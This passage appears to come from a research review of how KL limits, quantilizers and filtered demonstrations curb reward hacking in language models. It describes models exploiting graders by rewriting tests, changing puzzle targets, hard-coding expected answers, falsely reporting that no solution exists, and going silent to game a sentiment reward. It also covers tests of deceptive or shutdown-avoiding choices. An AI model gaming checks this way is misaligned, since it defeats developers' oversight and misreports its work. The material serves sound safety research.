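Cohen and colleagues ran such a test on the pretrained version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. Mixtral was also the base model for regularization. After each student reply, a small classifier called DistilBERT rated how positive the wording was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received the rating as its reward. Each conversation began from the same opening and ended at 256 tokens, the word pieces a model reads and writes. Happy students are plausibly a sign of good teaching in ordinary conversations, but few people would want a teacher who only maximized that rating.

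The usual method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of KL divergence. The researchers could not make this work, because a penalty small enough to let the agent learn became insignificant once the agent found a high-reward strategy. They instead designed the agent's network so that its total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set budget, which they raised gradually during training. Three runs had a final budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits) and four had 10 nats (about 14 bits). They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

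With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty turns are so short that many fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish the pattern. Continuing it then used little more, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to a silent conversation staying silent. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more turns. With 10 nats, it did not have enough budget to make that switch or reliably force empty replies, but it used nearly all of its budget moving toward silence and succeeded part of the time.

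Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations, kept the total budget the same, and trained the agents further. Empty turns were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, whereas the agents should have behaved more like Mixtral if divergence per token were what mattered. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit total divergence, not divergence per token.

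GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of conversations and preferred plain Mixtral's to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. It also preferred the 10-nat agent's conversations to the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%, so a larger budget made the teaching worse.

The authors note that a policy within 10 nats of the model can consist of behavior that has a probability of about one in 22,000 under the model. They judge it implausible, without having counted, that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who repeatedly said nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent was probably further from the people who wrote the text than from the model. However, web text contains badly formatted transcripts with empty turns, and if Mixtral learned silence from those, the problem was in the data and a filter could have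 removed it.

According to the paper, the experiment does not directly confirm the theorem, because both Mixtral and the RL training are too weak. In the theorem, the bad policy is simple because a short program can search for whatever earns the most reward, whereas in the experiment, silence is simple for other reasons and happens to earn a lot of reward. The experiment did show that a predictive model still allows simple, unlikely behavior, and that RL finds it.

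Behavior that few teachers would show required a departure from Mixtral of between 14 and 29 bits, so Δ = 20 is a reasonable illustration. A quantilizer choosing among whole conversations would need a q of about one in 22,000 to depart from Mixtral by 10 nats (about 14 bits). A quantilizer choosing each of the teacher's replies at q = 0.01 could depart that far in three replies.

### KL limits in recent training

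Cutting-edge language models are no longer all KL-regularized RL agents, although the paper's abstract describes them that way. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work sometimes omits the KL penalty, citing the training of GLM-4.5 and Olmo. Dropping the penalty removes its limit on how far the resulting model can move from human text.

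Keeping the KL penalty can prevent most of the improvement RL was meant to provide. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, trained with RL on medium and hard programming problems where it could exploit the grader. Without a penalty, its reward-hacking rate reached 49.8% under one of the prompts tested. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but largely by preventing the model from changing at all. The model's accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model's under every prompt. Cohen and colleagues had earlier had the same difficulty tuning a fixed penalty.

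KL limits can also fail when the base model is a perfect copy of the demonstrators. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites work by Kwa and colleagues on rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that very large overestimates are rare but not rare enough to ignore. If the base model produces some output once in a million draws and the reward overrates it by 1,000 points, an agent that produces it 1% of the time gains 10 points on average while diverging from the base model by only about 0.12 bits. A quantilizer is less exposed because it uses only the ranking of the outputs, so the size of the error doesn't matter. At the same divergence, it could make the output only about 9% more likely than the base model does.

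Another approach corrects the reward without changing the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating responses unlike those in its data. A KL penalty made the policy much better when it was trained with an ordinary reward model, but worse when it was trained with the pessimistic one. This suggests that a better proxy score can provide some of the protection against exploits that developers have relied on the base distribution for, though it does not test Cohen and colleagues' scenario, in which a capable agent meets a situation unlike any in the data.

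### Imitation without selection

Cohen and Hutter, who coauthored the theorem, argue that imitating people is not dangerous in itself, though the theorem might seem to imply that it is. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), they point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An imitator that did so would be easy to distinguish from a person, and training pushes the imitator toward being indistinguishable from one.

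One of the six counterarguments Cohen and Hutter answer is close to Theorem 1. In 2019 David Krueger suggested that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one and act on it. They reply that an imitator's hypothesis has to explain all of its data, and a hypothesis on which people act like people in most contexts and like perfect optimizers in a few special ones is cumbersome. They add that people never act optimally in the sense of first seizing the world's resources, so a capable imitator could distinguish human behavior from optimal behavior.

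Theorem 1 relies on cumbersome hypotheses of this kind, but the two papers do not contradict each other. An imitator that samples from its own predictions will seldom act on the hypothesis with a switch, because that hypothesis is unlikely. With Δ = 20 and no selection (q = 1), the chance is about one in a million. Selection can multiply that chance by up to 100 at q = 0.01, and can raise it up to certainty at q = 0.000001. An RL agent that searches for high reward can reach the same probability without drawing a million samples.

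Cohen and Hutter's argument is about human extinction and barely addresses lesser failures. For example, a faithful imitator of programmers will hard-code an expected answer about as often as they do. The argument also relies on extrapolation, because there is no record of what people would do if they could suddenly take total control, and some might take it.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy changes how the imitator handles uncertainty, using the design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and keeps every one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives, where an ordinary Bayesian imitator would use the average. These lowest values usually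 sum to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks a demonstrator what to do.

Suppose three equally weighted hypotheses remain, and they put the probability of an exploit at 0%, 1% and 10%, with an honest program making up the rest. The ordinary imitator produces the exploit 3.7% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never produces it, writes the honest program 90% of the time, and asks for help the other 10%. In the programmer example, the pessimistic imitator would probably ask for help on the first task of 2030, and the answer would count against the hypothesis that the programmers had switched.

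With this change, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do, provided the true description of the demonstrators is among the remaining hypotheses. Any KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the demonstrators. The same reasoning should extend to a quantilizer that ranks asking for help below every answer. Its exploit rate would be at most the demonstrators' own exploit rate divided by q. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as a move from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

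Requests for help become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite even over an infinite period. But this guarantee is weak enough to allow a probability that falls as one over the square root of the number of steps, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. Someone who can answer has to be available for each request, or the agent has to stop.

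Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator. The exact version needs a weight for every possible program, and Cohen and colleagues say that approximating it with a practical amount of computation is an open question. They know of no leading language model trained this way. One candidate is an ensemble of separately trained models, where the lowest prediction among them would stand in for the lowest among the remaining hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse ensembles where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Models trained on the same text may well share their mistakes, and *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* notes that correlated errors can persist in ensembles of reward models.

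The threshold α must also be very small. To be 99% sure of keeping the true hypothesis, the designer must set α below 1% of that hypothesis's initial weight, which is tiny because people are complicated and even their shortest description is long. With α this small, the imitator keeps many strange hypotheses and may ask for help far too often before it has seen enough data to discard them.

It is unclear how far this theory applies to real networks. Cohen and colleagues present Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and infer that learning systems may run into the same problem as they approach that ideal. But neural networks learn by adjusting parameters, not by weighing programs, and their preference for simple patterns need not match program length. A real network might treat a new programming language as an ordinary variation on the old ones and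 give a sudden switch to cheating almost no probability, or it might give cheating more probability than an ideal reasoner would.

The remedy would not remove the need for clean demonstrations either, because it limits the agent to what the demonstrators might do, including any exploits they write.

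## Experiments with curated demonstrations

Researchers have mostly tested filtering and quantilization separately. In 2019 Carey trained quantilizers on recorded human play but left any exploits in the recordings. More recently, researchers have removed exploits from demonstrations but then trained the models with RL, which has no 1/q limit on how much more likely an exploit can become.

### Quantilizers trained on human play

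Carey adapted three games so that the proxy score and the true score differ. In Mountain Car, a car starts between two hills and must reach a finish line on the right, losing one true point per time step. The proxy score at each step is how far right the car is, so a car that waits on the right-hand slope keeps collecting proxy points. In Hopper, a simulated robot earns true points for staying up and moving forward, and proxy points for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the ordinary game score. The true score is the game score minus a penalty for the time the ball spends trapped between the upper-right bumpers, where a player can keep scoring indefinitely by nudging the table.

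For each game, Carey trained a pure imitator, a neural network that learned to copy all the human runs. He trained the quantilizers the same way, but only on the runs with the highest proxy scores. He compared both with RL agents that maximized the proxy score.

The RL agents exploited the proxy in all three games. The car stayed on the hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers beat them on the true score in every game. In Mountain Car, the RL algorithm played well when Carey trained it on the true score, so the proxy caused its failure.

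Pure imitation was a harder baseline to beat, and only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat it. The other Hopper quantilizers did about as well as the imitator, and the Mountain Car and Video Pinball quantilizers did somewhat worse.

In theory, Video Pinball was the most favorable game for the quantilizer. It is the only one where the guarantee applies, because the bumper trick can lose a player hidden points but never earn any. The guarantee is that the quantilizer's performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q, where k is the demonstrators' average hidden loss. For pure imitation, the lower bound is its own average proxy score minus k. The quantilizer therefore has the higher lower bound only if selection raises the average proxy score by more than k/q − k. In Video Pinball, the proxy score showed no clear trend as q fell, so selection offered little benefit to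 offset the extra risk.

Carey also notes that his quantilizers were trained on only a sample of the base distribution and copied it imperfectly. The top 1% of runs was only about 38 runs in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball, where the network also had to learn from screen images.

Another advantage in Hopper was that human players who leaned forward more also tended to play better, so selecting for lean selected good runs. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) builds a theory of reward hacking on this kind of correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Its experiments used RL with a limit on how far the agent's state visits, and its actions in those states, could depart from the base policy's, as measured by χ² divergence. This improved the true reward in every test environment, whereas the usual limit on action choices was hard to tune in some. A quantilizer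 that selects among complete attempts keeps its χ² divergence from the base distribution to at most 1/q − 1 without any tuning.

An earlier experiment by Everitt and colleagues used no human demonstrators. Their agent moved around a grid with one, two or four good tiles, each worth 0.9, and a faulty tile that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm, spent almost all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilizing agent earned about as much apparent reward as Q-learning and much more true reward, though with much more variance. The best setting for selection depended on the number of good tiles, which a designer may not know in advance.

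Carey did not remove exploits from the demonstrations in any of his comparisons. He could have done so in Video Pinball, where he already had a function that detected when the ball was between the bumpers. He could have dropped the runs that relied on the trick, retrained the quantilizers, and seen how much further he could lower q.

### A filter that kept the exploits

Language model developers often train on demonstrations from a stronger model, a practice called distillation. The easiest way to clean this data is to keep only the answers that pass the tests. *Countdown-Code*, whose HumanEval results appear above, examines what happens when some of the passing answers are exploits.

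The task comes from the game Countdown, in which a player combines a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, a player can reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 with 83 − 96/6 − 10. The model receives two Python files, one with a blank for the expression and one with the test that checks it, and has to return both. The model can therefore fill in a correct expression, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that every answer passes.

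The proxy score is 1 if the returned test passes. The true score is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle. An answer with a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 0 is an exploit. Because the task is arithmetic, the researchers could count exploits exactly.

The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Of about 16,000 answers collected, the 15,599 that passed were kept. Roughly 190 of these (about 1.2%) were exploits. The model was not asked to cheat, though it was warned that only a passing test would earn a reward. When it could not find a solution, it sometimes rewrote the test.

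A filter that keeps whatever passes has zero recall on exploits, because exploits pass by definition. It removes only honest failures, which slightly raises the share of exploits among the rest. Exploits also cluster on hard puzzles, which the 1.2% average does not show. If the total was exactly 16,000, o4-mini failed openly on about 400 puzzles and cheated on about 190, so about a third of the puzzles it could not solve produced an exploit. These puzzles are the dangerous ones for a quantilizer, because few honest solutions would score as high as the exploits.

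*Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a larger open model with 35 billion parameters, warns of the same problem, that filtering by pass rate can promote exploits to positive training examples. The developers therefore chose their training data under the same safeguards they used in RL, including isolated workspaces, restricted tools and audits of what each program did. Their latest audit of 4,352 attempts confirmed four exploits, or about 0.09%, all from repeated attempts at one task. Even this rate gives a worst case of 9% at q = 0.01, though deleting that one task would have removed all four exploits.

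### What RL did with 1.2% contamination

*Countdown-Code* first trained eight open-weight Qwen and Llama models with RL alone. The reward depended on passing the returned test and formatting the answer correctly, and training never used the true score. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test. The other six got better at solving the puzzles.

The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on the 15,599 answers and repeated the RL. The models began RL with exploit rates close to zero, but several learned to exploit the test within about 100 training steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Both became worse at solving puzzles honestly. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The researchers suggest that differences in earlier training may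 explain Llama-3.1-8B's resistance, but they did not test this.

A developer who sampled answers from these models just after SFT would have seen little wrong. Exploits became common only when RL could keep raising the probability of any answer that passed. If the fine-tuned model produced exploits at the 1.2% rate in its data, RL would have had to raise that rate 80-fold to reach 96%, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could raise it to at most 12%. With best-of-100 sampling at the same 1.2% rate, the draws would include an exploit 70% of the time, although an honest answer with the same score would often be chosen instead.

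The demonstrations may also have taught a particular exploit. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used exploits in 96.3% of answers when it always chose the most likely next token, and in 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. Almost all of these exploits rewrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Given the puzzle above, the model wrote that an exhaustive search had found no solution, although one exists, and then made the test accept everything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from RL alone, used exploits about 60% of the time, always by changing the puzzle. It replaced the target of 57 with 175, the value of its own expression. Because these are different models, the demonstrations alone may not explain the choice of exploit.

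### Contamination share and number of exploits

To test the effect of the contamination rate, the researchers took sets of exactly 2,000 examples and replaced honest answers with exploits to reach 5%, 10% or 20% contamination. They fine-tuned three small models on these sets, then ran RL. The table gives the approximate exploit rates at the end of RL.

| Model | 5% contamination (100 exploits) | 10% or 20% (200 or 400 exploits) |
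|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

Higher contamination also made the exploits appear earlier in training. For Llama-3.2-3B, it affected only how early they appeared, since all three versions ended up with about the same exploit rate.

The concentration of exploits seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after training on the full set, with about 190 exploits among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% with only 100 exploits among 2,000. The researchers contrast this with Souly and colleagues' finding that a fixed number of poisoned examples was enough regardless of dataset size. However, the smaller set also gave the model much less training on honest examples, which confounds the comparison between the two training sets.

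The results for Qwen2.5-3B are hard to interpret because the experiment has no set of 2,000 examples without exploits. Without SFT, the model learned to exploit the test about 60% of the time. After SFT with 5% contamination, its rate leveled off at about 19%. The two figures come from different measurements, but they suggest that mostly honest demonstrations can make a model less likely to learn to cheat.

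### Spread to other programming tasks

The researchers also gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and a harder collection of LeetCode problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and kept the rest hidden. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, judged whether each program that passed the visible tests was an exploit. Its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81).

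The two Qwen2.5 models had large increases, and the exploit rate of Qwen3-8B on HumanEval also rose, from 3% after SFT to 17% after RL. The rates on LeetCode were lower, at 14% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 10% for the other two models. The models had learned to rewrite tests in the Countdown task, but on HumanEval they mostly stored the expected answers. One function was supposed to return a number's largest divisor smaller than itself, but it always returned 1, which was correct for both visible tests.

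The researchers left out programs that failed the visible tests, so a quantilizer that returned a random passing program would produce exploits at about these rates. However, the figures pool the passing programs from all problems, which gives the hardest problems little weight because few programs pass on them. A quantilizer that must answer every problem would probably produce exploits more often.

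### Removing every exploit

The researchers removed every exploit from the 15,599 answers, repeated the SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model, and ran the same RL with the same flawed reward. Exploits stayed near zero throughout RL, and the true score reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition.

With about 190 examples removed, the model solved most of the puzzles instead of almost always cheating. This is good evidence that exploits in the demonstrations caused the later hacking. But the same model had not learned to cheat from RL alone, so clean demonstrations may only have avoided introducing a problem. A stronger test would be to run SFT with clean demonstrations on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which found exploits without any demonstrations, but the paper doesn't report this experiment.

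The filter was also perfect, unlike real filters. A filter with 90% recall would have left about 19 exploits in the data, or 0.12%, and one with 99% recall would have left about two. The experiment has no results for exploit rates between zero and 1.2%, so it isn't clear whether 19 exploits would have been harmless or enough to start the same process. The researchers also didn't report whether the model with clean demonstrations behaved better on HumanEval.

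### Penalties, prompts and what they cost

The researchers also tried three ways to suppress hacking in the contaminated model during RL. They penalized detected exploits by p, so that an honest solution earned 1, an exploit earned 1 − p, and a failure earned 0. They added a mild or strict instruction not to modify the test. They also used inoculation prompting, in which the prompt describes the exploit during training but not afterward.

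| Method | Exploit rate | Honest performance | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing exploits before SFT | Near zero | About 78% | An exact check of every demonstration, once |
| Penalty during RL | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving | A detector that runs on every answer during RL |
| Mild instruction | Below 20% | About 40% | Knowledge of the exploit |
| Strict instruction | Below 20% | Fell to zero | Knowledge of the exploit |
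| Inoculation prompting | Close to zero once the instruction was gone | Fell early, then partly recovered | Knowledge of the exploit |

Larger penalties worked better, and their effect carried over to other tasks. As the penalty increased, the exploit rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. Even the largest penalty, p = 0.75, left an exploit worth 0.25, so the model still gained from cheating on puzzles it could not solve. Setting p = 1 would mean training on the true score, which requires an exact check of every answer.

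Every exploit in the Countdown task changes the given numbers, the target or the test, so comparing the returned files with the originals is enough to decide when to apply the penalty. This check would miss a stored answer on HumanEval, which leaves the tests untouched.

Checking the demonstrations is also less work than checking the answers during RL. The researchers checked about 16,000 demonstrations once. Five passes of RL over 4,000 puzzles, with eight answers each, would produce 160,000 answers to check, and every new training run would require checking again. The researchers recommend filtering the demonstrations where an exact check is feasible and using a penalty otherwise.

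All of this evidence comes from one arithmetic game with an exact check that takes little compute. The exploits were blatant and took a single step, and the models could edit their own tests, which many real systems prevent. The researchers say that the task doesn't cover exploits that a model spreads over a long interaction or hides in its reasoning.

### Curation without an exact check

In most programming work, no simple check can tell an exploit from an honest solution, so filtering demonstrations takes judgment. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes a set of cybersecurity models whose developers had another language model audit each successful attempt before it could enter the SFT data. Only the strongest model available gave reliable verdicts, and the audits cost substantially more than producing the attempts. The auditor counted an attempt as reward hacking only if the record showed that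 the program had modified or bypassed the evaluator. This standard helps keep honest examples from being discarded, but it may let subtler exploits through.

*IR³* (2026) proposes filtering a model's answers after RL has taught it to hack. The method estimates which features of an answer the model's training rewarded and separates the legitimate ones from those linked to hacking. It then discards answers that score well because of the hacking features and fine-tunes the model on the rest. The method relies on the model still answering honestly some of the time, and on the estimate being accurate enough to identify the hacks.

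Developers can also collect demonstrations on easier tasks. The o4-mini exploits came from puzzles it couldn't solve, so demonstrations on tasks within the demonstrator's ability should contain fewer exploits. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) offers some support from RL, where an easier set of coding tasks slowed reward hacking, made it less common and preserved performance gains. Doubling training from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the results, so the easier tasks did more than delay the hacking. However, this approach leaves out hard tasks, where a quantilizer most needs clean examples.

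*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's coding agents often found a published fix for a bug and copied it, which satisfied the tests. The developers created new training examples from such cases, rather than removing existing ones, and added them to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT. They also cleaned the coding environments, screened them for weaknesses and audited the training, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new examples.

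Demonstrations can also set a target for the reward. In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) trained models to get about the same reward as a human-written answer to the same prompt, instead of maximizing it. One task was to continue a movie review in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Ordinary RL without a KL penalty got nearly the maximum reward, but its reviews scored close to zero for naturalness. The model that aimed for the human reward did better than both the untrained model and SFT on the demonstrations. RL with a carefully tuned KL penalty could also match the human rewards, but small changes in the penalty had drastic effects.

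This method needs a reward that scores human answers differently from exploits. It would not have helped in the Countdown task, where an honest solution and an exploit both score exactly 1, so a model that rewrote the test would hit the target every time.

### Thresholds from other kinds of bad data

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on data with 10% incorrect answers sharply reduced its performance and safety, and that the model became catastrophically unreliable when less than half the data was correct. The paper concludes that developers should avoid unnecessary fine-tuning unless they can guarantee the quality of the data. In the Countdown experiments, 1.2% contamination did little visible harm after SFT but a great deal after RL. A contamination threshold measured just after SFT may therefore be far too high for a model that will later go through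 strong optimization.

The result also depends on the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers, then tested it with and without a system prompt that shared features with the insecure examples. With that prompt, the probability of harmful answers rose with the share of insecure code. But on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, so a single threshold can mislead.

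Examples also differ in how much harm they do. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as incorrect medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers estimated each training example's influence on the model's behavior and tested the effect of removing 20% of the bad examples. Depending on which ones they removed, the rate of harmful answers fell by 5 percentage points or rose by 10. If exploits behave the same way, a filter with low recall could be worse than no filter, and two filters with the same recall could have opposite effects.

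Removing every visible bad example may not be enough. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), models trained on sanitized examples from a teacher with a destructive habit showed that habit at a rate 20 points higher than a matched control.

### Selecting from a cleaned model

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of quantilization on a model trained with filtered demonstrations. The models from the Countdown experiments would suit such a test. A researcher could draw 100 answers per puzzle from the model with 1.2% contamination and 100 from its clean counterpart, return a random passing answer from each set, and count the exploits with the exact check. The puzzles that o4-mini couldn't solve would be the most informative.

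Experiments that select among answers from unfiltered models give some idea of what to expect. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used a base model with 1.4 billion parameters and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts with imperfect proxy reward models. A separate reward model stood in for the true reward. Where reward hacking occurred, true reward peaked at some number of draws and fell beyond it. The severity of the hacking depended on how far the proxy departed from the true reward.

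*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) tests something closer to a quantilizer on real tasks, because exploits were already rare in the base model. At every turn, a second model chose the most promising of several possible actions. The researchers flagged attempts in which the agent edited the tests, wrote to the reward file or copied the reference solution. These made up 0.9% of attempts without selection and 0.7% with it, so selecting at every turn did not make exploits more common, even though it could have in the worst case.

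However, the selector judged actions by their apparent progress, not by the test results that exploits were designed to satisfy. A quantilizer that ranked actions by test results would favor exploits more directly. Even the progress-based selector sometimes chose badly. In one task, it picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's online code repository, reasoning that the source code probably contained the expected answer.

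## Experiments that filter or add pretraining text, and what filtering costs

Pretraining shows a model how some programmers cheat before the model sees any curated demonstrations. Filtering the pretraining text might remove knowledge of how an exploit works, such as how a Python class can define its own equality test to make every comparison succeed. It might also make the model less likely to use exploits it could easily write.

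If a model doesn't know a trick, a quantilizer's selection has almost nothing to amplify, and a new prompt won't bring out the trick unless it contains an explanation of it. But if the model knows the trick and seldom uses it, its low exploit rate holds only under the conditions tested.

Experiments on text about reward hacking and AI behavior have measured how models tend to behave, and experiments on filtering biology and medicine text have measured what models know. Nobody appears to have filtered coding exploits out of pretraining text and then counted how many the model produced, so the evidence on whether this would make exploits rarer is indirect.

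### Adding documents about reward hacking

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether text about cheating changes how often a model cheats, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents about a fictional version of Claude. In the pro-hacking set, Claude hacks its reward whenever it can, and Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit. In the anti-hacking set, Claude never hacks and the environments are secure. The documents discuss reward hacking without demonstrating it. Both sets use words related to reward hacking and machine learning about equally often, so any difference in their effects should come from what the documents claim.

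The researchers trained pretrained models further, making three passes over either the pro-hacking set (about 150 million tokens) or the anti-hacking set (about 92 million). The models were an internal series of different sizes, the largest labeled XL, and a separate pretrained version of Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The main measure was a set of tasks that tempted the model to cheat. One asked for a persuasive phone review based on a list of specifications, and the model cheated if it exaggerated features or played down reported problems. A language model judged each answer. Some criteria were vague enough that an honest answer could count as a hack, so the rates in the table probably overstate deliberate hacking.

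| Model | No added documents | Pro-hacking documents | Anti-hacking documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The anti-hacking documents cut Haiku's rate by a factor of 1.4, so a quantilizer could apply about half a bit more selection with the same worst case. Results were less consistent in the smaller models. The pro-hacking documents did not raise the rate in the L model, and the anti-hacking documents did not lower it in the S model, which often failed to stay on task.

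The anti-hacking documents also made the XL model reason more often about how to earn reward. It did so in 0.5% of its answers before the extra training, 2.2% after training on the anti-hacking documents, and 7.3% after training on the pro-hacking documents. Hu and colleagues think the anti-hacking documents had this effect because some of them argued that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward.

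Another test was closer to the exploits that matter for programming. The model solved simple Python problems and could see the code that would grade its answers, including comments explaining that a submission could overwrite the test function. The researchers first gave the Haiku models a short round of RL that rewarded only correct formatting. The model without added documents then tried to overwrite the test function in 0.02% of its answers, compared with 0.09% after pro-hacking documents and 0.01% after anti-hacking documents. At q = 0.01, those rates give worst cases of 2%, 9% and 1%. The gap between 0.02% and 0.01% is only one exploit in 10,000 answers, which is weak evidence that the anti-hacking documents helped.

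More realistic later training removed most of these effects. Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models either SFT on conversations or RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. After either, attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or close to it. The increase in deception from the pro-hacking documents also disappeared, except under one version of RL, which left a rise in deceptive reasoning from 0.1% to 1.5%. Ordinary reward hacking stayed slightly higher after the pro-hacking documents, though some of the differences were too small to be reliable. The anti-hacking documents still reduced reward hacking after RL but had no effect on it after SFT. The researchers suggest that SFT erases more because it trains on outside examples, while RL trains on the model's own answers.

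The documents may still have affected how the models responded to bad rewards. In a further experiment, the researchers used SFT to make reasoning about reward rare in all the models, then ran RL in an environment that accepted both honest and hacked answers. Hacking rose in every model, but those trained on pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward far more often than the others. Measuring the models just after SFT would have missed this difference, as it did for contaminated demonstrations in the Countdown experiments.

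Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. They gave the models a lot of text on one subject, all at the end of pretraining, whereas real discussions of reward hacking are scattered across the web. They also only added text, so the experiment does not show that removing the natural discussions would lower the exploit rate.

### Filtering text about AI compared with adding better examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared filtering text out of the training data with adding text to it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI systems.

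The researchers measured models' tendency to choose misaligned actions, not their tendency to hack rewards. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends through means such as deception or avoiding shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

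For the filtered model, the researchers removed documents that mentioned AI companies, famous fictional AIs or general terms such as "large language models". They also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents.

For the other models, they left the web text unchanged and added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the tokens. Each document described an AI in a situation like one in the test questions. The AI took the aligned action in one set of documents and the misaligned action in the other. Many of the aligned documents showed the AI considering the misaligned action and rejecting it.

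The researchers wrote documents only for the 2,671 questions that came from articles, and held out 1,503 questions from textbooks to test whether the effect would spread. They also tested the models after post-training, which consisted of SFT followed by training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. In the last column, the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

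| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Unfiltered plus misaligned examples | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered plus aligned examples | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Filtered plus aligned examples | 4% | 4% | 7% |

If these were exploit rates, filtering would be worth about half a bit of extra selection before post-training and about 0.3 bits after it. The aligned examples would be worth about 2.3 bits before and 1.9 after. Filtering added little when the aligned examples were already in the data, and Tice and colleagues conclude that the small gain doesn't justify the complexity of filtering at scale or the risk of losing useful text.

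The unfiltered model's 45% is close to the 50% that choosing at random would give. This model also had the strongest bias toward one answer position, so part of its score may reflect indecision. The filtered model may have been better at choosing between the two actions or less inclined toward the misaligned one, and the questions can't be used to tell which.

The misaligned examples made the model slightly worse before post-training, but afterward it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did (21% of the time against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. The benefit depends on timing, since models that saw the misaligned examples only near the end of training chose the misaligned action about 42% of the time after post-training.

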